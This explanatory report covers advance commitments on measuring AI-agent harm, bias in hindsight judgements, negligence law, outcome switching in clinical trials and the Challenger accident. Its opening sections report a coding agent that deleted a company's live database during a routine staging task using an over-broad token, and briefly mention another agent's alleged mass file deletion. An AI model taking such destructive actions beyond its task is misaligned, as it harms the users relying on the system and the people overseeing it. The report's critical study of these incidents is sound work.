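# Fixing Measures of Harm Before Deploying Autonomous AI Systems

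## What it means to fix a measure of harm in advance

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human direction of each step. Before deploying an agent, its developer or the business that uses it can write down what will count as harm, how to judge the harm's severity, and what will follow at each level of severity. Such a statement, published before any harm occurs, is an advance commitment. Large AI developers have published advance commitments since 2023, but these mostly address catastrophes, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon, and largely leave out the ordinary damage that agents do.

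A case from April 2026 shows the gap. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using a coding agent for a routine task in its staging environment, the copy of a system that engineers use for testing. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the company's live database. The deletion took nine seconds. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reported that rental firms lost access to bookings and customer records for more than 30 hours, and that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that three months of reservations had gone. The data was back within about two days. The hosting company, Railway, kept offsite backups for disasters, and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes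 company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that Railway took only 30 minutes to restore everything once Crane had reached its chief executive.

How serious this incident was depends on what one counts. No records were permanently lost, but every rental business that relied on the platform went without service for 30 hours or more. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, classified the case as an "AI Incident" with "significant data loss", although the data had been recovered. All of these descriptions are defensible. None of the public accounts refers to a scale that the parties had agreed beforehand, so the customer, the host and the maker of the agent could each choose a measure afterwards, and each had reasons to prefer a different one.

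### The parts of an advance commitment

An advance commitment starts from a harm unit, meaning a measure of harm with a stated quantity and denominator, such as dollars lost per incident. "Harm unit" is not an established technical term, but older industries have long used such measures. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites both as models for AI. The denominator matters as much as the quantity, because ten accidental deletions in a hundred agent sessions is a far higher rate than ten in ten million.

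The next part is a severity scale, an ordered set of levels, each with a written test. Some tests are numerical and others are mostly descriptive. The UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. The definition used by FEMA, the US emergency agency, refers to "extraordinary levels" of casualties, damage or disruption. Two officials rating the same event should reach the same level with the British test, but might not with the American one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, quotes both definitions and says that AI developers share no standard number of their own.

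A threshold is the point at which something has to happen. It takes effect only after a finding, which is a formal decision, based on stated evidence, that an event or a model has reached it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a good test of whether a threshold is specific enough: several evaluators with access to the same resources should agree on whether it has been reached. The finding is followed by a response, which can range from a written review to a halt in development. Finally, a revision rule sets who may change the text, what notice and reasons they must give, and whether new wording applies to past events. Such texts do change, and METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023.

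Suppose PocketOS and its suppliers had written such a commitment (the figures that follow are invented). They measure each incident in customer-hours without booking data, and separately count the records still missing after seven days. Level 2 begins at 1,000 customer-hours, and level 3 at any permanent loss of customer records. An engineer at the hosting company determines the level within a day, using server logs. At level 2, the agent cannot delete anything until a person has reviewed its access. Changes to the wording apply only to later incidents. If 100 rental firms use the platform, a 30-hour outage comes to 3,000 customer-hours and is level 2, whether the person judging it has read Crane's first post or the later news of the recovery. The count of missing records stays provisional for a week, which is sensible because Crane believed on the first day that the data was permanently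 lost.

### Harm, risk and capability

The invented example measures harm that has happened. Most published commitments from AI developers measure something else, and much of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish between three quantities.

Harm is the damage an event has done, and people can count it, though sometimes slowly. Risk concerns events that may happen, so people can only estimate it. Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Capability is what a model is able to do, whether or not anyone uses it to do damage, and evaluators can test it by giving the model tasks.

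Capability, risk and harm were distinct in the PocketOS case. The capability was the agent's ability to find an access token (a stored digital key) on a user's machine and use it to send the host, Railway, a delete command. The agent presumably also had that ability on days when nothing went wrong. The risk depended on the surroundings. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account, and that a delete command sent this way took effect at once, while the same action on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours. The harm then depended on the offsite backup. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by software, which lowers the risk without changing the agent's capability.

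A risk threshold is a limit stated as a likelihood of a given amount of harm. In its simplest form it caps an expected value, the probability of an event multiplied by its severity:

expected harm = p × s

A one-in-10,000 chance of an event that kills 10,000 people has an expected harm of one death, the same as an event that is certain to kill one person. Few people regard the two as equal, which is one reason to set several limits, with a lower permitted probability at each higher level of severity. Koessler and colleagues find that regulators more often use several such limits than one.

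Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled and capability thresholds as more usable. A capability threshold is a specified ability that triggers predetermined safeguards once a model has it. Evaluators can look for the ability before release, whereas estimating risk also requires assumptions about who will use the model, with what intent and against what defences. Such estimates are still very unreliable for AI. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose that a company first decide how much risk is too much, then map the pathways from a model's abilities to harm, and set the trigger at the ability where the estimated risk would exceed the limit. Day-to-day decisions would rest mainly on that trigger. The computing power used to train a model is an even cruder proxy for risk, but it is useful as a first filter because developers know it early. The EU's AI Act, for example,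 presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop these ideas, contains a worked example that shows what happens when a developer skips the first step. An if-then commitment is a promise to apply named safeguards or halt if a model reaches a capability threshold. Karnofsky's threshold is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and the chance of success must be substantial, for instance above 10 percent. If a model can do this, the developer may release it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Failing that,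 the developer should not even keep the model. Yet a footnote leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, so the commitment has a fairly precise threshold and response but no defined unit of harm.

Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a risk limit in advance prevents motivated reasoning about what level of risk is acceptable and makes a company more likely to act on its own estimates. They also concede that a fixed limit gives the company an incentive to produce low estimates. A developer that must stop at a 1 percent risk, for example, has a reason to arrive at an estimate of 0.9 percent. An advance commitment therefore moves some of the pressure to find a convenient answer from the limit to the estimate, which outsiders can at least check if they have access to the work.

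A measure fixed in advance may also be the wrong one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. The usual compromise is to include a rule for revising the measure.

### What autonomy changes

Any product can cause damage that its maker and its users later describe differently. Agents make this problem worse, partly because each supervisor has more actions to oversee. A user who approves every command can stop before the destructive one, but a user who hands over a whole task sees only the result, and a deletion that takes nine seconds leaves no time to step in. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation, made in September 2026, that another coding agent, Claude Code,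 had removed a large store of work.

Abdelwahab, who sees agents from the host's side, adds that they take more turns than people do and that their actions are less closely tied to the request. They often have no working model of the "blast radius", the range of things a failure will damage, and after a mistake they tend to carry on where a person would stop and ask for help. A single error can therefore spread through several systems before anyone classes it as an incident. Railway has an interest in stressing the agent's part, but its account agrees with Crane's on the sequence of events.

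They agree less on the cause. Crane blamed "systemic failures" across the industry and complained that Railway's system had not asked for confirmation. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, spoke of a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions and used an outdated command. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's own screens had not made the narrower type of token an obvious choice. A narrower token, a delayed deletion or a request for approval would each have prevented the outage, so there is no natural way to divide its 30 hours between the companies. If each company counts only the harm that it alone caused, the total may be zero. A rule written beforehand can avoid this by counting every event in which an agent's action was a necessary step, whoever else contributed.

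Small incidents also add up. Suppose a fleet of agents carries out a million tasks a day and does some damage in one of every 100,000. That makes ten incidents a day, perhaps none of them above the lowest level of a scale that rates each event separately. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky acknowledges that if-then commitments fit this pattern badly. They suit a few discrete catastrophes that developers can foresee and prevent, and he thinks it may be better to notice gradual harms and react to them. This is a serious objection to using if-then commitments for everyday agents, but it has less force against harm units. A rate per thousand tasks captures the accumulation that a test of each event misses, and a company can choose the rate that will trigger a response before it knows the actual rate.

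### Where the commitments came from

The published commitments grew out of the worry about catastrophe. METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023 with Karnofsky's help. Anthropic released the first example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy covered only cases in which a model directly causes large-scale devastation, either because people misuse it or because it acts autonomously against its designers' intent (Anthropic, 2023). In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic wrote that perhaps the policy's most notable feature was a promise to pause scaling up its models, or delay their release, whenever the company's safety procedures fell behind.

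A week later METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out what a good policy should contain: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Accountability included a ban on rushed or opaque changes to the policy itself. These components cover most of an advance commitment, from the threshold to the revision rule, but they don't include a unit of harm or a severity scale, because the limits consist of observations about dangerous capabilities. METR hoped the format would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought the worry premature, since a developer would halt only if the dangerous capabilities appeared. It also expected voluntary promises to be insufficient. OpenAI published its own framework before the end of 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

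Governments then took up the idea. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to publish safety frameworks before a further summit in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests its most capable models and what it does when they become dangerous. In the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories agree to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, check whether a model has breached them, and in the extreme not develop or deploy it at all. They also agree to disclose and explain publicly any change in their approach. Each company chooses its own measure, which may use capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting of deployment,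 provided that someone can assess whether a breach has occurred. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), welcomed the agreement and said that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

Four more companies signed later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025, and nine of those frameworks contained capability thresholds. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, while IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents.

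Part of this is no longer voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to measurable tiers of risk. Neither has yet made the frameworks exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that readers would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. In July 2026, with legal deadlines close and fuller versions published, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still found that leading developers' frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

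## How knowing the outcome changes judgements of risk and blame

When a safety framework contains no number, someone has to supply one after an incident, when they already know the outcome. Psychologists have studied how such knowledge affects judgement since the 1970s, and they distinguish two effects. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows it. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. It can appear even when everyone agrees on the probabilities.

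### Probability estimates before and after

The founding experiments date from 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Baruch Fischhoff gave about 370 students at two Israeli universities short descriptions of real events, such as a British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes for each. One group estimated the probability of each outcome from the description alone. Four other groups read the same text plus a sentence saying which outcome had happened. For most of these groups, the stated outcome was false. Students who weren't told an outcome gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, students gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

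The outcome also changed which facts students thought mattered. One line of the text said that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.28 among those given no outcome.

In a second experiment, 80 students learned an outcome and had to answer as they would have done without it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. Another 94 students guessed how other students who didn't know the outcome had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. Jurors and accident investigators are in a similar position, because they have to work out what somebody else could have expected.

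Replications have given mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication attempts, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 people and found an average effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of the answers. The same team repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people and found d = 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, preregistered their plan before collecting data and found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, with a pooled estimate of only 0.12. They and Pinto (2024), the other failed replication, both measured depressive symptoms and reported their results in almost the same words, so the two studies may rest on the same data.

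Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, put the typical effect between these figures. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies and found a correlation of r = .17, or a d of about 0.35. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found a d of 0.39. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65 percent of the people who don't. Hindsight bias is therefore probably real but modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that it depends on how familiar people are with the task, and that almanac-style quiz questions can produce unusually large effects.

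### Judging a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether outcomes affect how people judge a decision when they know the probabilities. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but which kills 8 percent of patients. Participants knew this risk in both versions of the case, but on average they rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

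Participants may have suspected that the physician knew more than they were told, so Baron and Hershey also tested simple gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated a man who turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300 at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Ratings even changed with the result of the option he had not chosen.

This finding has held up better than Fischhoff's. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure (d = 1.10). When the patient had made the decision, the effect was smaller (d = 0.77). These effects are large but come from a single scenario. Nobody rated the decision without an ending,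 so the experiment can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

The replication also suggests that outcome bias partly reflects people's beliefs about how decisions should be judged. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their participants whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. In the replication, only 44 people clearly took that view, and even they showed the bias (d = 0.64). Most of the others thought the outcome should count. A company that defends a deployment as reasonable at the time appeals to a standard that many people apparently don't share.

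Judgements of blame can depend on how bad an outcome was, as well as on whether it was bad. Baron and Hershey cite a 1966 experiment by Walster, in which people held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. They do not consider this plainly irrational, because severe damage may be evidence of negligence when the people judging don't know what the driver knew. But participants in the replication assigned slightly more responsibility after a successful operation (6.01 out of 7) than after a failed one (5.51), perhaps because "responsible" can mean credit as well as fault. *To Blame is Human*, a quantitative review of severity and blame in large-scale crises, treats the choice between words such as "blame" and "responsibility" as a possible influence on the results. People who design incident forms must also choose between these words, and their choice may affect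 the answers they get.

### A flood precaution on trial

The experiment closest to an incident review is *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995). It uses a standard test of negligence in American law, the Hand formula, under which a defendant should have taken a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. The law requires a jury to use the probability as it stood before the accident.

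Kamin and Rachlinski played a half-hour recording with slides to 76 Stanford undergraduates. A third of them heard a planning committee discuss whether the city of Duluth should pay an operator to watch a new drawbridge in winter, in case ice and debris trapped under it caused a flood. The others heard the same witnesses in a trial, after the city had declined to hire an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood $1 million, so hiring one was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10 percent. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge.

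Of the 25 students who acted as committee members and judged before any flood, six (24 percent) wanted the city to hire the operator. Of the 26 who acted as jurors in the ordinary trial, 15 (57.7 percent) held the city liable for not hiring one. Most jurors therefore found the city negligent for a choice that about three quarters of the committee members had made on the same evidence.

The experiment has limits. The participants were students who judged alone, the trial included no instructions on the burden of proof, and a trial may invite blame in a way that a committee meeting does not. The experiment also does not show which group was right, because people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. Among students who favoured the precaution, average estimates were similar whether they judged before the flood (15.9 percent) or after it (17.8 percent). Some students may have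 reached a verdict first and then chosen an estimate above or below 10 percent to justify it.

For advance commitments, the most useful feature of the design is that it gave every participant the same loss, cost of prevention and threshold. It left only the probability for them to estimate, and that was enough to change the verdict.

### Why the outcome is hard to set aside

Fischhoff argues that people who learn an outcome immediately fit it into what they already know, so that it all makes sense. They give more weight to facts that point towards the outcome and less to the rest. They do this so easily that they don't notice, and afterwards they can't return to their original view. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where one could have got lost. Another possibility is that people start from a probability of 100 percent, because the event happened,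 and then adjust downwards too little.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people remember their own predictions. In early 1972 Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events on President Nixon's coming trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. What a safety team wrote before an accident is therefore better evidence of what it expected than what its members remember a few months later.

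A third explanation is motive, since it is flattering to believe that one knew all along and may be comforting to think that a bad result was inevitable. The evidence that this is the main cause is weak. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found an asymmetry in the pooled data that suggests cognitive causes instead. *Hindsight Bias in Depression* describes two experiments in which people imagined themselves in everyday situations that ended well or badly. Those with more depressive symptoms judged the bad endings, but not the good ones, as more foreseeable and more inevitable. That pattern is hard to explain as self-protection, although it suggests that mood plays some part.

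### What reduces the bias

If motive is a minor cause, appeals to fairness should do little, and experimenters have found this. In the earlier work that Kamin and Rachlinski review, experimenters did not reduce the bias by telling people to try harder, making the task more personally relevant, rewarding unbiased answers or warning people about it. Restructuring the task or making people consider other possible outcomes reduced the bias somewhat, but no known technique removed it.

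Kamin and Rachlinski tested a version that a court could use. In a second trial group, the judge warned that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked the jurors to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The defence lawyer made a similar appeal. These appeals made almost no difference, and 56.0 percent still held the city liable. This is probably because nobody checked whether the jurors did the exercise, whereas participants in the successful experiments had to state reasons or list supporting facts. A verdict form that makes jurors write out the alternatives might work better, though Kamin and Rachlinski did not test one.

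Hiding the outcome would work best, but a jury in a negligence case knows that something went wrong. A company could come closer by giving a reviewer the files from several deployments as they stood on the day of release, without revealing which of them ended in an accident. A milder remedy for outcome bias is to draw attention to the decision-makers' intentions before asking for a rating. Aiyer and colleagues cite 2016 work by Sezer and others in which this reduced the bias.

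Scientists often defend preregistration as a protection against hindsight bias, but the first direct test found no evidence that writing down a prediction helps. *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* (Blank, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports that preregistration was unrelated to how expected the researchers said their results had been (r = −.01), and that Blank's team now thinks psychologists have overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

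This casts doubt on the hope that writing down an estimate will keep its author's judgement clear. It matters less for advance commitments, because a reader can still look up a written prediction whatever its author has come to feel. The evidence is also limited, because the researchers chose for themselves whether to preregister, and the survey measured whether they felt they had expected the result without comparing it with their prediction. The review procedure still has to make the reviewer start from the recorded figure, because keeping it on file probably changes nothing by itself.

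### Foreseeability in negligence law

Courts will face the same difficulty when AI agents injure people. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, examines American negligence law, where foreseeability can decide whether the defendant owed a duty of care, whether they breached it, and whether the breach was a close enough cause of the injury. In one of Abungu's hypothetical cases, a hospital agent that schedules operations wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. The claimant would describe the risk broadly, perhaps as a scheduling agent ranking patients wrongly, while the developer would describe it narrowly, as a particular chain of machine decisions that nobody had seen before. If the court accepts the narrow description, the claim fails, and the developer avoids liability because its agent was unpredictable.

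Abungu answers that developers choose this unpredictability when they favour performance over designs that people can interpret. Courts should therefore treat physical injury through misalignment, malfunction or misuse as a foreseeable kind of harm when they decide whether a developer owes a duty. Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, two legal scholars whom Abungu discusses, also think it should be enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. This would remove most of the guesswork about probability from the question of duty, but only by settling that question in the claimant's favour. Abungu would keep a detailed inquiry into the facts at the stage of breach, where courts apply the Hand formula and hindsight bias would affect their judgement. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not apply to an outage like the one at PocketOS.

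Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, propose calculating foreseeability. In their example, a driverless car hits a child who has run into the road after a ball. The burden is the extra cost of behaving as a reasonable car would have, and the expected loss is the sum of the losses from each possible outcome, weighted by probability.

| Setting | Burden of the precaution | Expected loss | Result |
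|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet neighbourhood | 28,000 | 1,162,965 | Foreseeable |
| Busy highway | 1,878,000 | 868,190 | Unforeseeable |

The burden is much higher on the highway because an abrupt stop could cause a rear-end crash and kill the passengers. A child's death would rank the same on any severity scale in both settings, but the legal result differs.

The label "unforeseeable" is questionable here because a danger can be foreseeable and still cost too much to prevent. Kamin and Rachlinski use the same formula to ask only whether the precaution was reasonable. The more promising part of the proposal is a library of standards for particular scenarios, which experts check for reasonableness. But Kraus and colleagues would also let experts add missing scenarios later, and an expert who adds one after a crash will know the outcome.

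### What a severity scale leaves open

Under the invented commitment for PocketOS, everyone would rate the outage as equally severe, but they could still disagree about whether anybody should have seen it coming. After the deletion, an access token with full permissions looks like an obvious hazard. Judging whether it looked like one the day before means estimating how likely a deletion was at that point, and the Duluth experiment suggests that knowing the outcome can change that estimate even when people agree on the size of the loss.

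An advance commitment therefore needs a recorded probability as well as a severity scale. The record should give the event, the denominator, the date, the evidence behind the estimate, and the time or money any rejected precaution would have required. A hypothetical entry might estimate a one in 2,000 chance per month of use that an agent with an unrestricted token deletes live data, and note that restricting the token would take an engineer two days. A reviewer could then ask whether the estimate was reasonable given the evidence, which is a narrower question than whether the accident was foreseeable.

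Judges may often be right to use the outcome. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, points out that this is rational when the defendant may have known the risk and is now unable or unwilling to reveal it. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a developer's private tests had shown a 10 percent chance of an accident or a 1 percent chance. Once an accident happens, the odds are ten to one that the tests had shown the higher figure. The outsider can infer this without bias because the developer has not disclosed the results, and developers of AI agents usually know far more about their tests than the people the agents harm. If a company discloses a dated estimate with the evidence behind it, outsiders have much less reason to infer what it knew from what went wrong.

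The estimate may be too low, by mistake or by design. A single accident is weak evidence of this, but agents repeat similar tasks often enough to provide a check. If a company recorded an estimate of one damaging error per 100,000 tasks, and a million tasks then produce 200 errors instead of the expected 10, a reviewer can conclude without hindsight bias that the estimate was wrong. Baron and Hershey also accept outcomes as evidence when decisions are repeated, and compare this to learning what is in a deck by drawing cards from it.

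After a harmful event, hindsight bias and outcome bias usually make outsiders' judgements harsher. Kamin and Rachlinski worry that defendants who took reasonable care will lose, and that others will overspend on precautions in response. The company, by contrast, has an interest in calling the harm unforeseeable or minor. These pressures are unlikely to cancel out, because they act on different people, and the company's own staff will often classify the event before any outsider sees the evidence.

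A dated risk estimate limits what either side can argue later. A developer that recorded a one-in-20 chance of serious damage and released the agent anyway can't easily call the damage unforeseeable, and a claimant will struggle to show that a well-supported estimate of one in a million was careless. But a high estimate is evidence against the company that recorded it, which gives a cautious company a reason not to record any. The laboratory studies provide little evidence of how strong this incentive is, because their participants were mostly judging other people's decisions and had nothing to lose by the verdict. Organisations that have reclassified their own results and accidents provide better evidence.

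## How organisations have redefined results and accidents after the fact

Reframing means changing what counts as harm, or how severe an event is rated, after the event has happened. The best measurements of a similar practice come from medicine, where researchers publicly register what a clinical trial will measure and anyone can compare the registration with the published article. Accidents are harder to study in large numbers, but official inquiries have reconstructed a few in great detail.

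### How outcome switching works

A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and a dozen other things. Before it starts, the researchers name one or two of these as primary outcomes, which they will use to judge whether the drug worked, and list the others as secondary outcomes. They record both kinds in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which dates the entry and keeps earlier versions.

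Outcome switching is a mismatch between the outcomes in a trial's registry entry and those in the published article. According to the literature review *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, researchers may drop a registered primary outcome, add an unregistered one, swap a primary outcome with a secondary one, or change when they measure an outcome.

The danger is that chance produces some impressive results in any large set. By the usual test, a treatment that does nothing has a 5 percent chance of showing a statistically significant difference, for better or worse, on any single outcome. With k independent outcomes, the chance of at least one such result is

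1 − 0.95^k

Testing 14 independent outcomes at the 5 percent level gives a 51 percent chance of at least one false positive. Real outcomes tend to move together, which lowers the figure, but a researcher who picks the outcome after seeing the data still has a much higher chance of a false positive than the 5 percent that readers assume.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87 percent) had discrepancies that required a correction. Trialists had planned about 14 outcomes per trial. They correctly reported 76 percent of the primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new. All five journals endorsed a guideline that requires authors to declare such changes. Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about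 all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

The 87 percent figure includes minor lapses, since one missing secondary outcome was enough to require a letter. Thirteen trials (19 percent) left out a primary outcome altogether. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge researchers' motives. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change, because researchers often have good reasons to depart from a plan. They also added two measures at the end of their own study and declared the addition.

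### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8 percent) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so almost half might have reported a success if researchers had been free to choose their main measure after seeing the results.

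A switch from placebos to effective treatments as the comparison for new drugs is an unlikely explanation, because the share of trials using placebos hardly changed (60 percent before 2000 and 64 percent after). Industry money is also an unlikely cause, because it would push results towards success. Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

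Kaplan and Irvin say that their design cannot show causation. Their results are also harder to interpret because they counted a trial as registered if it entered the registry at any time before publication. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when the registry came into use, so many of these researchers probably registered partway through. Registering late can still stop researchers from choosing among finished results, but it is a weaker commitment than registering at the start.

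Later studies show that registration alone does not stop researchers from switching outcomes. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a review of 27 studies, found that a median of 31 percent of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* examined 559 published trials. Only 389 had registered a clear primary outcome in advance, and a third of those changed it. In gastroenterology and liver research, *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found major discrepancies in 27 percent of 285 trials, most often in when the outcome was measured. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found switching in 23 of 101 trials, and none of the 23 articles mentioned it.

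A registry makes switching detectable, but somebody still has to compare the entry with the article and act on the result. The comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. Editors had the power to act, but they sometimes disagreed with the rule their journals had endorsed. The *New England Journal of Medicine* said it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching was acceptable if it did not affect the main results.

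### O-ring damage before the Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, and the design assumed the gas would not damage them at all. Gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, but those shuttles had returned safely.

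Since December 1982, NASA had listed the O-rings in the shuttle's boosters as "Criticality 1", its label for a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. After a flight in spring 1985, engineers found erosion of a secondary ring, which meant that the primary ring had failed. In July NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had dealt with the problem. The booster project's manager then waived the constraint for one flight after another, including Challenger's last. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody raised a problem with the boosters at the final review before that launch.

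NASA therefore had a written severity level, threshold and response, but nothing stopped one manager from repeatedly setting the response aside. Officials had also changed how they measured danger. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, described how they were reassured by an earlier flight on which a ring had eroded by a third of its radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when cut through a full radius, so they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that any erosion was a sign that the design was not working.

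Past success was also weak evidence of safety. Twenty-four shuttle flights had returned before Challenger's final flight. If each flight had carried a 10 percent risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row would still have been about 8 percent.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found unexpected damage, analysed it, judged it tolerable and flew again. Each safe return seemed to confirm their analysis, and the tolerated damage became the baseline for judging the next case. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan as writing that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because engineers and managers had come to believe that it was safe to fly. In her account, people were following their workplace's norms, and an outsider could see the departure from the original standard more easily than they could.

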